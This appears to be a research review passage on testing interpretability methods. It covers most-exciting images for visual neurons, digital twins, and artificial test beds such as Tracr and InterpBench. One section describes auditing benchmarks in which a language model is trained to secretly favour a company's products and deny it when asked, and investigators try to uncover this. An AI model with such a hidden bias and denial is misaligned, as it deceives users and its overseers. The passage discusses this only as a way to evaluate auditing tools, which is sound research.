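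The calculation assumes that the errors are independent of the true responses, which may not hold. Training favors cautious predictions when the response is uncertain, so an ideally trained twin would already have applied the correction. For images like those in its training set, a prediction of 4 would then mean an average response of 4. But a gradient search can produce images outside that range, where training doesn't ensure that the correction is right. The varied images that Ding and colleagues designed for mouse V1 excited the neurons less than the twin had predicted, which is consistent with too small a correction.

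Researchers can't show a neuron every image, so they can't prove by recording that one is optimal, but they can test the claim by searching for a better one. Walker and colleagues suggested a second pass through the loop, with images close to the MEI, to refine the estimate of what the neuron prefers. A live search of the kind Ponce and colleagues ran could also start from the MEI. If the responses kept rising over the generations, the MEI was not the best image. Otherwise, the claim would have survived a serious test, though a very different image might still work better.

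### Two neurons with the same best image

An image that really is optimal may still say little about the neuron. Consider two neurons that respond to mixtures of two patterns, a vertical stripe and a horizontal one. An image is a pair of numbers x giving the amount of each, with a norm of at most 1. The neurons compute

f₁(x) = max(0, w · x)

f₂(x) = max(0, w · x − max(0, u · x))

where w = (1, 0) picks out the vertical stripe and u = (0, 1) the horizontal one. The first neuron responds to the vertical stripe whatever else is in the image. The second responds to it too, but a horizontal stripe suppresses the response.

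Both neurons have the same MEI, the pure vertical stripe (1, 0), and respond to it with 1. Adding some horizontal stripe suppresses the second neuron, while adding a negative amount uses up contrast without increasing its response. The first neuron responds to the image (0.6, 0.8) with 0.6. The second stays silent because its drive, 0.6 − 0.8, is below zero.

"This neuron responds to vertical stripes" would describe the first neuron well and the second poorly. Showing each neuron its most exciting input cannot reveal this difference, even with more repeats, because their true responses to that image are identical. Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this for artificial units.

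Other images easily reveal the difference, because the two neurons respond differently to every image that contains positive amounts of both stripes, a quarter of all possible directions. Searching for varied images that keep 85% of the peak response would also reveal it. The first neuron stays at or above that level until the image is turned about 32 degrees towards the horizontal stripe, but the second only until about 8 degrees. In the other direction, the limit is 32 degrees for both.

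So the best evidence about what a neuron encodes comes from experiments that go beyond the MEI. In one such experiment, Ding and colleagues showed mice images built from two rival descriptions.

Researchers can also compare designed images with what earlier experiments established. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model that predicts brain responses to optimize images for seven visual regions, with five random starts for each. The images for V1 were dense fields of small oriented edges, and those for V4 contained curves two to three times as large. Images for a region known to respond to motion showed streaks resembling frozen movement, although the search produced only still images. Images for a face region had facial features, and those for a region that responds to places had straight lines.

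The agreement is encouraging, especially because optimizing a still picture would not obviously produce streaks. But it concerns whole regions and broad categories that were already familiar. This kind of agreement would not distinguish a neuron that responds to vertical stripes from one that responds to them only when no horizontal stripe is present. Researchers most need the method where the selectivity is unknown, and there they have nothing to compare the images with.

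The claim that the method works in general is even harder to support, because every result in an animal depends on both the twin and the search. A poor search in an excellent twin may miss the best image and still find one that drives the neuron more strongly than a Gabor. If an image does nothing in the animal, the twin may be poor even though the search was excellent. Neither result by itself shows which part was at fault. Finding out would require varying the twin and the search separately, on neurons chosen without regard to how well the twin predicts them. Most closed-loop experiments selected neurons that the twin predicted well, which suited their purpose but leaves the general claim mostly untested.

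### Would the animal expose the known failures of feature visualization?

Feature visualization has several known problems in artificial networks. Recording from a neuron would reveal some of them there, but the simple test of showing the neuron its MEI misses most of them.

| Problem | Would showing the MEI reveal it? | A more suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The search exploits a quirk of the network | Yes, if only the twin has the quirk | Show the MEI and compare the response with the prediction |
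| The image prior adds content that the unit doesn't need | Usually not | Remove parts of the image and record again |
| The unit responds to several different things | No | Search for varied images, from many starting points |
| The peak reveals little about other responses | No | Show images for which rival descriptions predict different responses |
| The image takes a different route through the network than photographs do | No | Record in earlier areas too, and compare with photographs |
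| People misread the picture | No | Ask people to predict responses to new images, then record them |

Testing on an animal is most clearly useful for catching quirks of the digital twin. If the search ends in fine-grained noise that excites only the model neuron, the animal's neuron will barely respond. Artificial units offer no such check, because there is no stand-in and the noise really does activate the unit. If the living neuron also responded strongly to a meaningless-looking pattern, the image would pass the test and be just as hard to interpret as one made for an artificial unit.

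A generator might draw a whole pepper for a neuron that responds to shiny green skin. The pepper excites the neuron because of its skin. Unless the rest of the pepper suppresses the response, the recording will confirm that the image excites the neuron, and the researcher may conclude that the neuron detects peppers. Showing the animal the skin alone would correct this mistake. Ding and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they blanked out parts of MEIs.

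The route by which an image excites a neuron is harder to check. An MEI might excite a V4 cell through different V1 neurons than the photographs that excite the cell do, and an electrode in V4 alone can't detect the difference. Researchers could compare the routes inside the twin, but the twin's layers need not correspond to the stages of the visual pathway. Geirhos and colleagues showed that deliberately tampering with a network can make its visualizations misleading, which is a risk for the twin but not for the animal.

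### Equal predictions from different networks

A twin can also predict a neuron well while working quite differently inside. Lima and colleagues examined eight twins of mouse V1 with linear probes and found more than one such case. The table shows the pair that disagreed on orientation and, below it, a second pair with nearly equal prediction scores. Guessing would score 0.125 on orientation and about 0.5 on the other two tests, whose scores average over easy and hard versions.

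| Image-processing part | Prediction of neurons | Orientation | Faint target | Direction of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |

In the second pair, which twin is better depends on the probe. Orientation is easier to read from the RegNet twin, while a faint target and the direction of motion are easier to read from the AlexNet twin. The difference for the faint target may not be real, because it is about as large as the variation between training runs of the RegNet twin. The orientation difference is clearer. The motion difference is consistent but small, and both twins score close to chance on motion.

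Lima and colleagues also measured how evenly each twin's internal activity was spread across dimensions. The twins that predicted better had more evenly spread activity, which was closer to that of mouse V1 but still more concentrated. The paper cites earlier work in which twins predicted single neurons well without matching how activity was spread across the population, and forcing them to match it made their predictions worse.

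Lima and colleagues did not design any MEIs, so we don't know whether the paired twins would produce different ones. A linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum can extract, and a twin may hold the same information in another form. The prediction scores are averages over neurons, so two twins with the same score may predict different neurons well.

Two digital twins could make perfect predictions and still differ inside. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) points out that models with identical predictions for all images can hold the relevant information in different formats. In one model, a single unit may carry everything needed to predict a neuron, while in another the information is spread over many units. The paper measures this by limiting how many units the readout may use. Models can also compute the same responses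 in different ways. For example, max(0, a) equals (a + |a|) / 2 for every number a, so a circuit that sets negative drives to zero would respond identically on every image to one that adds the drive to its absolute value and halves the result. Only evidence about the circuit itself, such as its wiring or the effect of silencing one part, could distinguish them.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested how often good prediction identifies the right kind of network. They replaced the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew, then tried to identify that architecture from the network's responses to 3,200 images. The six candidates included the correct architecture, usually trained from different starting weights. Each candidate's score was how well a weighted sum of its features predicted the target's units, which is also how researchers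 build task-driven twins. The responses had no noise, so the conditions were better than in any animal experiment.

The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a different one did for several layers in three of the networks. For example, CORnet-S was the best match for some layers of ResNet-18. CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the same stage, so a neuroscientist who trusted the scores would have wrongly concluded that ResNet-18 has them too. In real recordings from macaques, Han and colleagues found that very different networks predicted V2, V4 and IT almost equally well, which makes it even harder to tell from scores alone which computation the cortex uses.

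### How hard is the test to pass?

The animal test is still hard to pass. An MEI lies far from the photographs that the twin learned from, so many wrong models would fail on it. Passing it is therefore much better evidence than passing a test that nearly every model passes. This is the best argument for giving weight to the closed loop, and several experiments support it.

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, used V4 recordings from three macaques that had viewed pictures of objects on natural backgrounds and abstract patterns produced by an optimization procedure. The researchers fitted models to the responses to object pictures and tested them on both kinds of image. With a model based on ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new object pictures was above 0.6 at 85% of recording sites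 and below 0.4 at none. For the abstract patterns, it was above 0.6 at only 38% of sites and below 0.4 at 40%.

Most sites pass the test on object pictures, so we learn little about a model of V4 when it passes. We learn considerably more when it passes on synthesized images. When the researchers fitted the readout to the synthesized images instead, it predicted responses to other synthesized images better, so missing features in ResNet-50 don't fully explain the failures. But this readout hardly worked for the object pictures. Fitting to each set of images seems to have produced a combination of features that suited only that set.

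Ren and Bashivan compared 38 networks and found that models based on networks trained to resist adversarial examples often generalized better. This may partly explain why Willeke and colleagues, whose V4 twin used such a network, saw no drop in accuracy from photographs to designed images. They also tested only neurons that the twin predicted well, so the choice of network cannot be the whole explanation.

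A similar gap appears in people. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, showed 284 artificial images to eight people who had previously viewed thousands of photographs in a brain scanner. The images included noise, gratings and single words. Models fitted to the responses to photographs predicted responses to the artificial images less well, and the errors grew with distance from the training data. Some models that had performed similarly on photographs also differed on the artificial images. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen over patches of cortex containing many cells, so these results concern populations of neurons rather than single cells.

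In V1, changing the kind of image seems to matter less. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* describes models fitted either to photographs or to one of four kinds of texture made from them. Each model predicted responses to all five kinds of image about equally well. The textures keep many of the photographs' local patterns, so they differ less from photographs than MEIs do. Still, the result suggests that how much a successful test proves depends on the brain area and on how unusual the images are. Wang and colleagues' mouse twin also generalized well beyond its training videos.

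A test on new stimuli can even expose a wrong mechanism, as Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) found in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*. They simulated a young zebrafish that swims along with moving stripes, so they knew every connection in its circuit of 36 units. A language model wrote and improved programs that predict the circuit's activity, using three patterns of motion, with a fourth reserved for the final test.

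The best program outperformed standard forecasting methods by almost a factor of ten on the familiar patterns, but its error rose sharply on the fourth. An analysis of its internal dependencies showed that this happened because the program largely left out the input that drives one group of cells and used nonexistent connections within the group instead. In a second search, the researchers also supplied a diagram showing which connections exist, but not their strengths. The best program from that search handled the new pattern much better. It also recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, and its error in the connections was more than 30 times smaller.

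The fish simulation is good evidence that new stimuli can separate right mechanisms from wrong ones when ordinary accuracy can't. It is weaker evidence that passing such a test is enough to show a mechanism is right, because the wiring diagram led the search to the right one. The simulation also had no missing cells or measurement noise. The researchers tested a new class of movement, whereas an MEI experiment typically tests one point at the top of each neuron's range.

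How demanding a test is also depends on which rival explanation it has to rule out. Suppose a neuron computes f₂ from the earlier example, but its twin has learned f₁. The twin's best image is the vertical stripe, (1, 0), with a predicted response of 1, and the neuron does respond with 1. The stripe also evokes a larger response than every control image, because it is the neuron's best image too. The experiment succeeds even though the twin has missed the suppression.

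The same experiment would have exposed the error if the twin had wrongly predicted a preference for fine-grained noise. It is a strict test for errors that move the peak, but it cannot detect errors that leave the peak in place. The best image for finding the missing suppression is an equal mixture of the two stripes, (0.71, 0.71), which a search for the most exciting image would never choose. The twin predicts a response of 0.71 to this mixture and the neuron is silent, which is the largest disagreement between f₁ and f₂ that any permitted image can produce.

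## Are neurons a better test of interpretability tools than networks whose workings are known?

For most purposes, neurons are not a better test. The suppression that the twin missed in the two-stripe example was easy to find because the neuron's formula was written down in advance, and nobody has the formula for a real neuron. Some researchers therefore test interpretability tools on artificial systems that they built themselves, so that they know the correct answer. These tests can show whether a tool found the right mechanism, which a recording from a real neuron cannot, but they can't show how well the tool works on a system that nobody designed.

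### Networks compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols. Its attention layers move information between positions in the sequence, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. All layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream.

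One of the programs computes, at each position, the fraction of the letters so far that are an "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each letter 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr translates the first step into an MLP layer and the second into an attention layer. It gives every variable its own direction in the residual stream, so the model needs only 14 numbers per position: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the fraction. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, so the model has four layers, of which the first and last do nothing.

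The known answer here is the program and where each step runs. Suppose a tool is used to find which layers matter. If it picks all four, it includes both working layers, but two of its four choices are wrong. If it picks only the MLP layer, its answer is correct but leaves out the layer that does the averaging. Finding what each layer computes is harder. A tool might correctly pick the MLP layer but wrongly describe it as a vowel detector, and comparing that description with the program would show the error.

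Lindner and colleagues suggested that others could use such models to test probes, methods that attribute an output to parts of the input, and causal tracing, which changes activity inside a network to find where a fact is stored. They concede that the compiled models are not necessarily realistic, although training could in principle arrive at the same weights. The reserved directions are the biggest problem. In trained networks, many features usually share a smaller number of dimensions, which is known as superposition. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are

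(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit then responds to all three features, so a picture of what excites it describes none of them properly. A tool that reads one unit at a time would do well on an unmodified Tracr model but badly on this one.

To study superposition, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream of their compiled models. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a single matrix to project the stream into fewer dimensions while preserving the model's computation. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition. These models are a harder test for an interpretability tool, and researchers can still check its findings against the original program.

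### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

*InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 small transformers whose weights come from training rather than from a compiler. Eighty-five of them use a Tracr model as their reference, and the other uses a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2, an early language model.

The training method swaps parts of a network's activity between inputs. For example, the reference model for the program that counts x's answers 1, 1/2, 1/3 on "xac" and 0, 0, 0 on "aac". If we run it on "xac" but replace its marks with those from "aac", it answers 0, 0, 0. The new network is trained to give the same answer when the matching part of its own activity is swapped in the same way. The strict version used here also trains the network so that swapping any part outside the circuit leaves the output unchanged. Without this requirement, the network could do some of the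 work in parts that the official answer leaves out, and a tool that correctly found those parts would lose points.

The GPT-2 circuit is a hypothesis about how the network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". *InterpBench* trains a smaller model to implement a simplified version of this circuit, so that version can serve as the known answer. The model has six layers with four attention heads each (a head is one of several units working in parallel in an attention layer) and a residual stream of 64 numbers.

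If each layer also has one MLP, this model has 30 parts. Many tools give every part an importance score, and the tester has to choose a cut-off. Suppose that eight parts belong to the circuit and the tool flags ten, six of them correctly. It has found 75% of the circuit, and 60% of the parts it flagged are correct. A lower cut-off would find more of the circuit, but usually a smaller share of the flagged parts would be correct. The tester can avoid choosing a cut-off by computing the probability that a randomly picked part of the circuit scores higher than a randomly picked part outside it. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

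The answer in *InterpBench* is a little less certain than with Tracr, because it depends on how well the training worked. It is also less detailed. The swaps treat a whole attention head or MLP as one part, so two networks could pass every swap while computing differently inside an MLP. *InterpBench* is therefore a better test of whether a tool finds the right parts than of whether it correctly describes what happens inside them.

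### Models with a hidden property

In a third kind of test, the tester gives a larger language model a secret property. For example, further training might make the model favour one company's products in its recommendations and deny this when asked. Investigators who know nothing about the training are given the model and some tools, and must find the property within a time limit.

Investigators are scored on whether they name the property and how long they take. This score alone doesn't measure the tool, because good investigators may find the property by asking the model enough questions. The test needs a second group with the same time and the same model but without the tool, and the tool's contribution is the difference between the groups. The test therefore needs many people, and its results are noisy because investigators differ a great deal.

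The tester can describe the property but doesn't know its mechanism, because training, not the tester, set the weights that produce it. Training may also fail to fully instil the property, or may add others by accident. An investigator who reports one of these accidental properties is right but will be marked wrong unless the tester checks the report against the model's behaviour.

Neurons are an attractive test because studying them resembles the job that people want interpretability tools to do. Mineault and colleagues list auditing as one way interpretability could make AI safer, because looking inside a model might reveal faults that are hard to find by questioning it. Locating the circuit in a 30-part transformer does not show that a tool can find such faults.

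These efforts have not yet produced an agreed way to score interpretability tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), proposes a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about a network's mechanism, but still lists evaluation and benchmarking among the open problems. It also cites recent calls for interpretability research to produce falsifiable and reproducible claims. Claims are easier to falsify when the network's workings are known, because they can be checked against the right answer.

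### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a system whose workings are known. They treated a simulated microprocessor from the Atari 2600, a games console, as if it were an animal. In a preprint of the paper, they explain that engineers understand such a chip at every level, from the overall flow of its logic to the behaviour of single transistors. Because they could also run any experiment they liked on the chip, they were not limited by a lack of data, which the preprint describes as the main problem in neuroscience according to a popular belief in the field.

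They found that many of the approaches, "when used naïvely", did not produce a meaningful understanding. Washburn writes in a news post about the study that the methods did not meaningfully describe how the processor works. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas writes that the aim was to highlight what can be missing from "understanding" when people apply current methods to large datasets from computing systems.

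This could happen with one standard method, removing a part to see what stops working. If removing a transistor stops one game but not others, the transistor seems to be specific to that game. But it may belong to a circuit that adds numbers, which the other games happen not to need in the same way. The observation is correct, and so is the prediction that removing the transistor again will stop the game again, but the description of what the transistor does is wrong. Similarly, a neuron may reliably respond to its MEI even though we have misdescribed what the neuron does.

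One objection to the comparison is that a brain may not be organized like a chip. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that an engineer can describe a chip's modules one by one and then combine them into a hierarchy. We don't know what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy of modules can summarize the brain. If it can't, a method made for brains may fail on the chip because the chip is a different kind of system.

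I find this argument only partly convincing as a defence of the methods, because a chip with clean modules ought to be easier to analyse than a brain. It is a stronger reason to doubt that a method that succeeds on the chip will also work on the brain.

The word "naïvely" also limits the result. A specialist who suspected that the chip contained adders would choose better experiments, just as a specialist in V1 knows to swap a Gabor's light and dark stripes. But a researcher studying a V4 neuron or a unit in the middle of a language model often has no such hypothesis. Jonas and Kording's recommendation that scientists test their methods on artefacts whose correct interpretation is known still holds despite both objections, and Tracr later applied the same idea to interpretability tools.

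### What the NeuroAI roadmap proposes

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the 2024 roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, makes three claims related to testing interpretability tools on the brain, but it doesn't quite recommend doing so.

First, researchers can study a digital twin with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network from its weights and activity. Mineault and colleagues suggest that a twin of a primate's whole visual system, if one were built, could show researchers how it forms representations that hold up under unusual conditions. They expect closed-loop and virtual experiments to help distinguish between possible circuit mechanisms. They also recommend recording how living neurons respond to adversarial examples, which would be a demanding test of the twin.

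The second claim is that interpretability researchers can use closed loops. A table in the roadmap pairs methods from neuroscience with methods from interpretability: inception loops with the search for images that most strongly activate artificial units, recordings of neurons' responses to a graded series of stimuli with the same measurements on artificial units, and maps of the brain's wiring with circuits traced through a network's layers.

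The best example from artificial networks is a family of units in an image classifier that respond to curves. Researchers first found candidates through feature visualization and by looking at the photographs that activated each unit. To establish that the units detect curves, they showed them drawn curves of varying orientation and curvature and measured the responses. They then tested their account of the mechanism by building a replacement circuit with weights set by hand, which reproduced the main findings from the trained network. Nobody can yet build such a replacement for a cortical neuron's circuit.

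Third, neuroscience and interpretability should borrow methods from each other. Neuroscience has already influenced interpretability, and Mineault and colleagues think interpretability researchers may have absorbed many of its insights. They call the opposite direction "underexplored" and recommend finding a few interpretability tools that have proved useful and applying them in neuroscience, particularly to digital twins.

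That recommendation assumes that the tools have been shown to work in artificial networks before anyone uses them on the brain. The roadmap describes AI interpretability as an ideal form of neuroscience, since researchers can measure every weight and activation without slow biological experiments. It also recommends new interpretability benchmarks, but these would draw on insights from neuroscience and cognitive science rather than score a tool by what a neuron does. Using neurons as ground truth for interpretability tools therefore needs an argument that the roadmap doesn't supply.

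### How the test beds compare

The table sets the artificial test beds beside a neuron in the visual cortex.

| | Compiled program or trained circuit | Model with a hidden property | Cortical neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | None, unless the tester adds it | None in the activity, though investigators vary | Large |
| Access to weights | Complete | Complete, if the tester allows it | Very little |
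| Ability to intervene | Any part, any value | Any part, any value | Limited |
| Main cost | Computing time | Investigators' time | Animals and recording time |
| What the tester knows | The mechanism | The description | The response |
| Built by the tester? | Yes | The property, but not the rest of the model | No |

The neuron comes off worst on every row but the last. The difference in cost is large. A single graphics card was enough to train the models in *InterpBench*. For twins of visual cortex, Mineault and colleagues combined the results of ten studies and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the recording time:

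FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

FEVE is the share of the explainable variance that the twin accounts for, t is the recording time, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and a and c are fitted constants. Extending the curves to an FEVE of 80% gave a recording time of 26 hours for macaque V4, compared with 8 hours for V1 in mice and only 3 for V1 in macaques. Mineault and colleagues regard these as best-case figures because the studies differed in their images and processing, and tested the twins on images like those used for training. With the best current probes, a session lasts three to four hours at most. Reaching 80% in V4 would take at least seven such sessions on the same cells, but a probe reinserted each day can't record from them again. A V4 twin is therefore likely to be fairly inaccurate, whatever method is used to produce MEIs from it.

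Besides lengthening the experiment, noise can make the data less useful. In a simulation in the roadmap, a network trained to copy the internal activity of a more robust one became more robust itself. This benefit shrank as the researchers added noise to the copied activity, and it eventually disappeared, even though the noise never exceeded 10% of the activity's size. The simulation didn't test interpretability tools, but many of those tools also compare patterns of internal activity, and noise in the cortex is usually much larger than 10%.

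Intervention matters most for testing claims about mechanism, such as the claim that a neuron gets its preference from two particular inputs. That claim is easy to check in a transformer but very hard to check in a monkey. In an artificial network, a researcher can delete a unit, or copy its activity from one input to another as *InterpBench* does in training. Neuroscientists can excite or silence chosen cells with light after giving them a light-sensitive protein, but Mineault and colleagues report that few laboratories use the patterned version of this method, which aims at particular cells.

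The last row is the main argument for testing on neurons. Someone who builds a test also decides what counts as a mechanism, and will tend to build mechanisms that people can describe. Every Tracr model has a short explanation because it was built from one. A tool that always returns short explanations could do well on a hundred such models and fail on a trained network that has no short explanation. Tool developers can also tune their methods to a public benchmark, much as researchers tuned the 2017 recipe for feature visualization to GoogLeNet. Neither shortcut works on neurons. Many V1 cells turned out to prefer corners and checkerboards, whereas a tester who built artificial cells from the textbook description would have made them prefer Gabors.

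But nobody designed the units of an ordinary trained network such as Inception-V1 either, and researchers can measure them exactly, intervene on them and show them any number of images. If the tester only needs a system they did not design, an image classifier is easier to study than a mouse. Real neurons belong to a different kind of learner, shaped by evolution and development, with cell types and feedback that most image classifiers lack. These differences matter a lot to someone who wants to use the tool in neuroscience, but less to someone who wants to use it on a language model, which resembles another artificial network more than it resembles V1.

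### An experiment that would combine them

The two kinds of test have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to run the same methods through both. Existing comparisons on living neurons have mostly ranked methods by how strongly their images excite a cell. A better experiment would use each method to predict a cell's responses to other images before anyone records them.

Suppose experimenters want to compare four methods: an MEI, the photographs with the highest predicted responses, a description written by a language model, and the features of a sparse autoencoder applied to the digital twin. They first choose the neurons, without regard to how well the twin predicts them. Each method then produces its pictures or description for every neuron. People who don't know which method produced each output study it and rate how strongly the neuron should respond to a set of new images. The experimenters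 publish these ratings before the recording so that nobody can reinterpret an output afterwards, for example by counting crosses as "corners". The raters should also see outputs that belong to a different neuron. If ratings based on those outputs are equally accurate, the method has captured something about the brain area but nothing specific to the cell.

The choice of new images determines how much the experiment can show. Mineault and colleagues mention stimuli that make the predictions of different models disagree as much as possible, and the same approach works for descriptions. For example, the two rival neurons with vertical and horizontal stripes predict responses of 0.71 and 0 to an equal mixture. If the response varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 20 trials has a standard error of about 0.22, so the predictions are more than three standard errors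 apart. For an image on which they differ by only 0.1, the same separation takes about 1,000 trials. The set should also include some ordinary photographs, because a method that does better only on images chosen for disagreement may be of little use on others.

Recording time need not be a serious obstacle in mouse V1. Calcium imaging records all the neurons in view for every image, so images chosen to distinguish the methods on one neuron can also test them on the others. Showing 300 images 20 times each takes about an hour and a half.

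The other half of the experiment uses an artificial visual system with planted cells. Tracr and *InterpBench* models take symbols as input, so the planted cells would have to be small image circuits instead: LN neurons, energy-model neurons, neurons with a suppressive stripe, and curve detectors with hand-set weights. The experimenters show this system the same images as the mouse, the same number of times. They add realistic noise to its responses, fit a digital twin to them, and apply the four methods only to the twin. They score predicted responses the same way as for the mouse, but here they can also inspect the circuit to check whether each description is true.

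It would be worth running the artificial half in stages. Applying the methods directly to the planted cells shows the errors from the methods and the raters. Applying them to a twin fitted to noiseless responses adds the twin's errors, and the full version adds the effect of noise. In an animal, one can't separate these effects.

The artificial half would also show how much to trust a description that passes a test in the animal. As an invented example, suppose a method describes 50 of 100 planted cells correctly. If 48 of the correct descriptions and 12 of the wrong ones pass a test on new images, 80% of those that pass (48 of 60) are correct. If the test consists only of showing the cell its MEI, and all the correct descriptions pass along with 40 of the wrong ones, only 56% of those that pass (50 of 90) are correct, hardly better than the 50% before testing. The experiment would supply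 real numbers for each method and each kind of test.

They would carry over to the mouse only if the methods make the same kinds of mistake on planted cells as on real ones. The 80% could be far too high for any kind of cortical cell that nobody thought to plant. To reduce this risk, people who did not develop the tools should plant the cells, keep the circuits secret until the scoring is finished, and include some cells that they themselves find hard to describe. Some of these could come from networks trained on natural images. The experimenters wouldn't know the answer beforehand, but they could test any proposed mechanism by intervening on the network.
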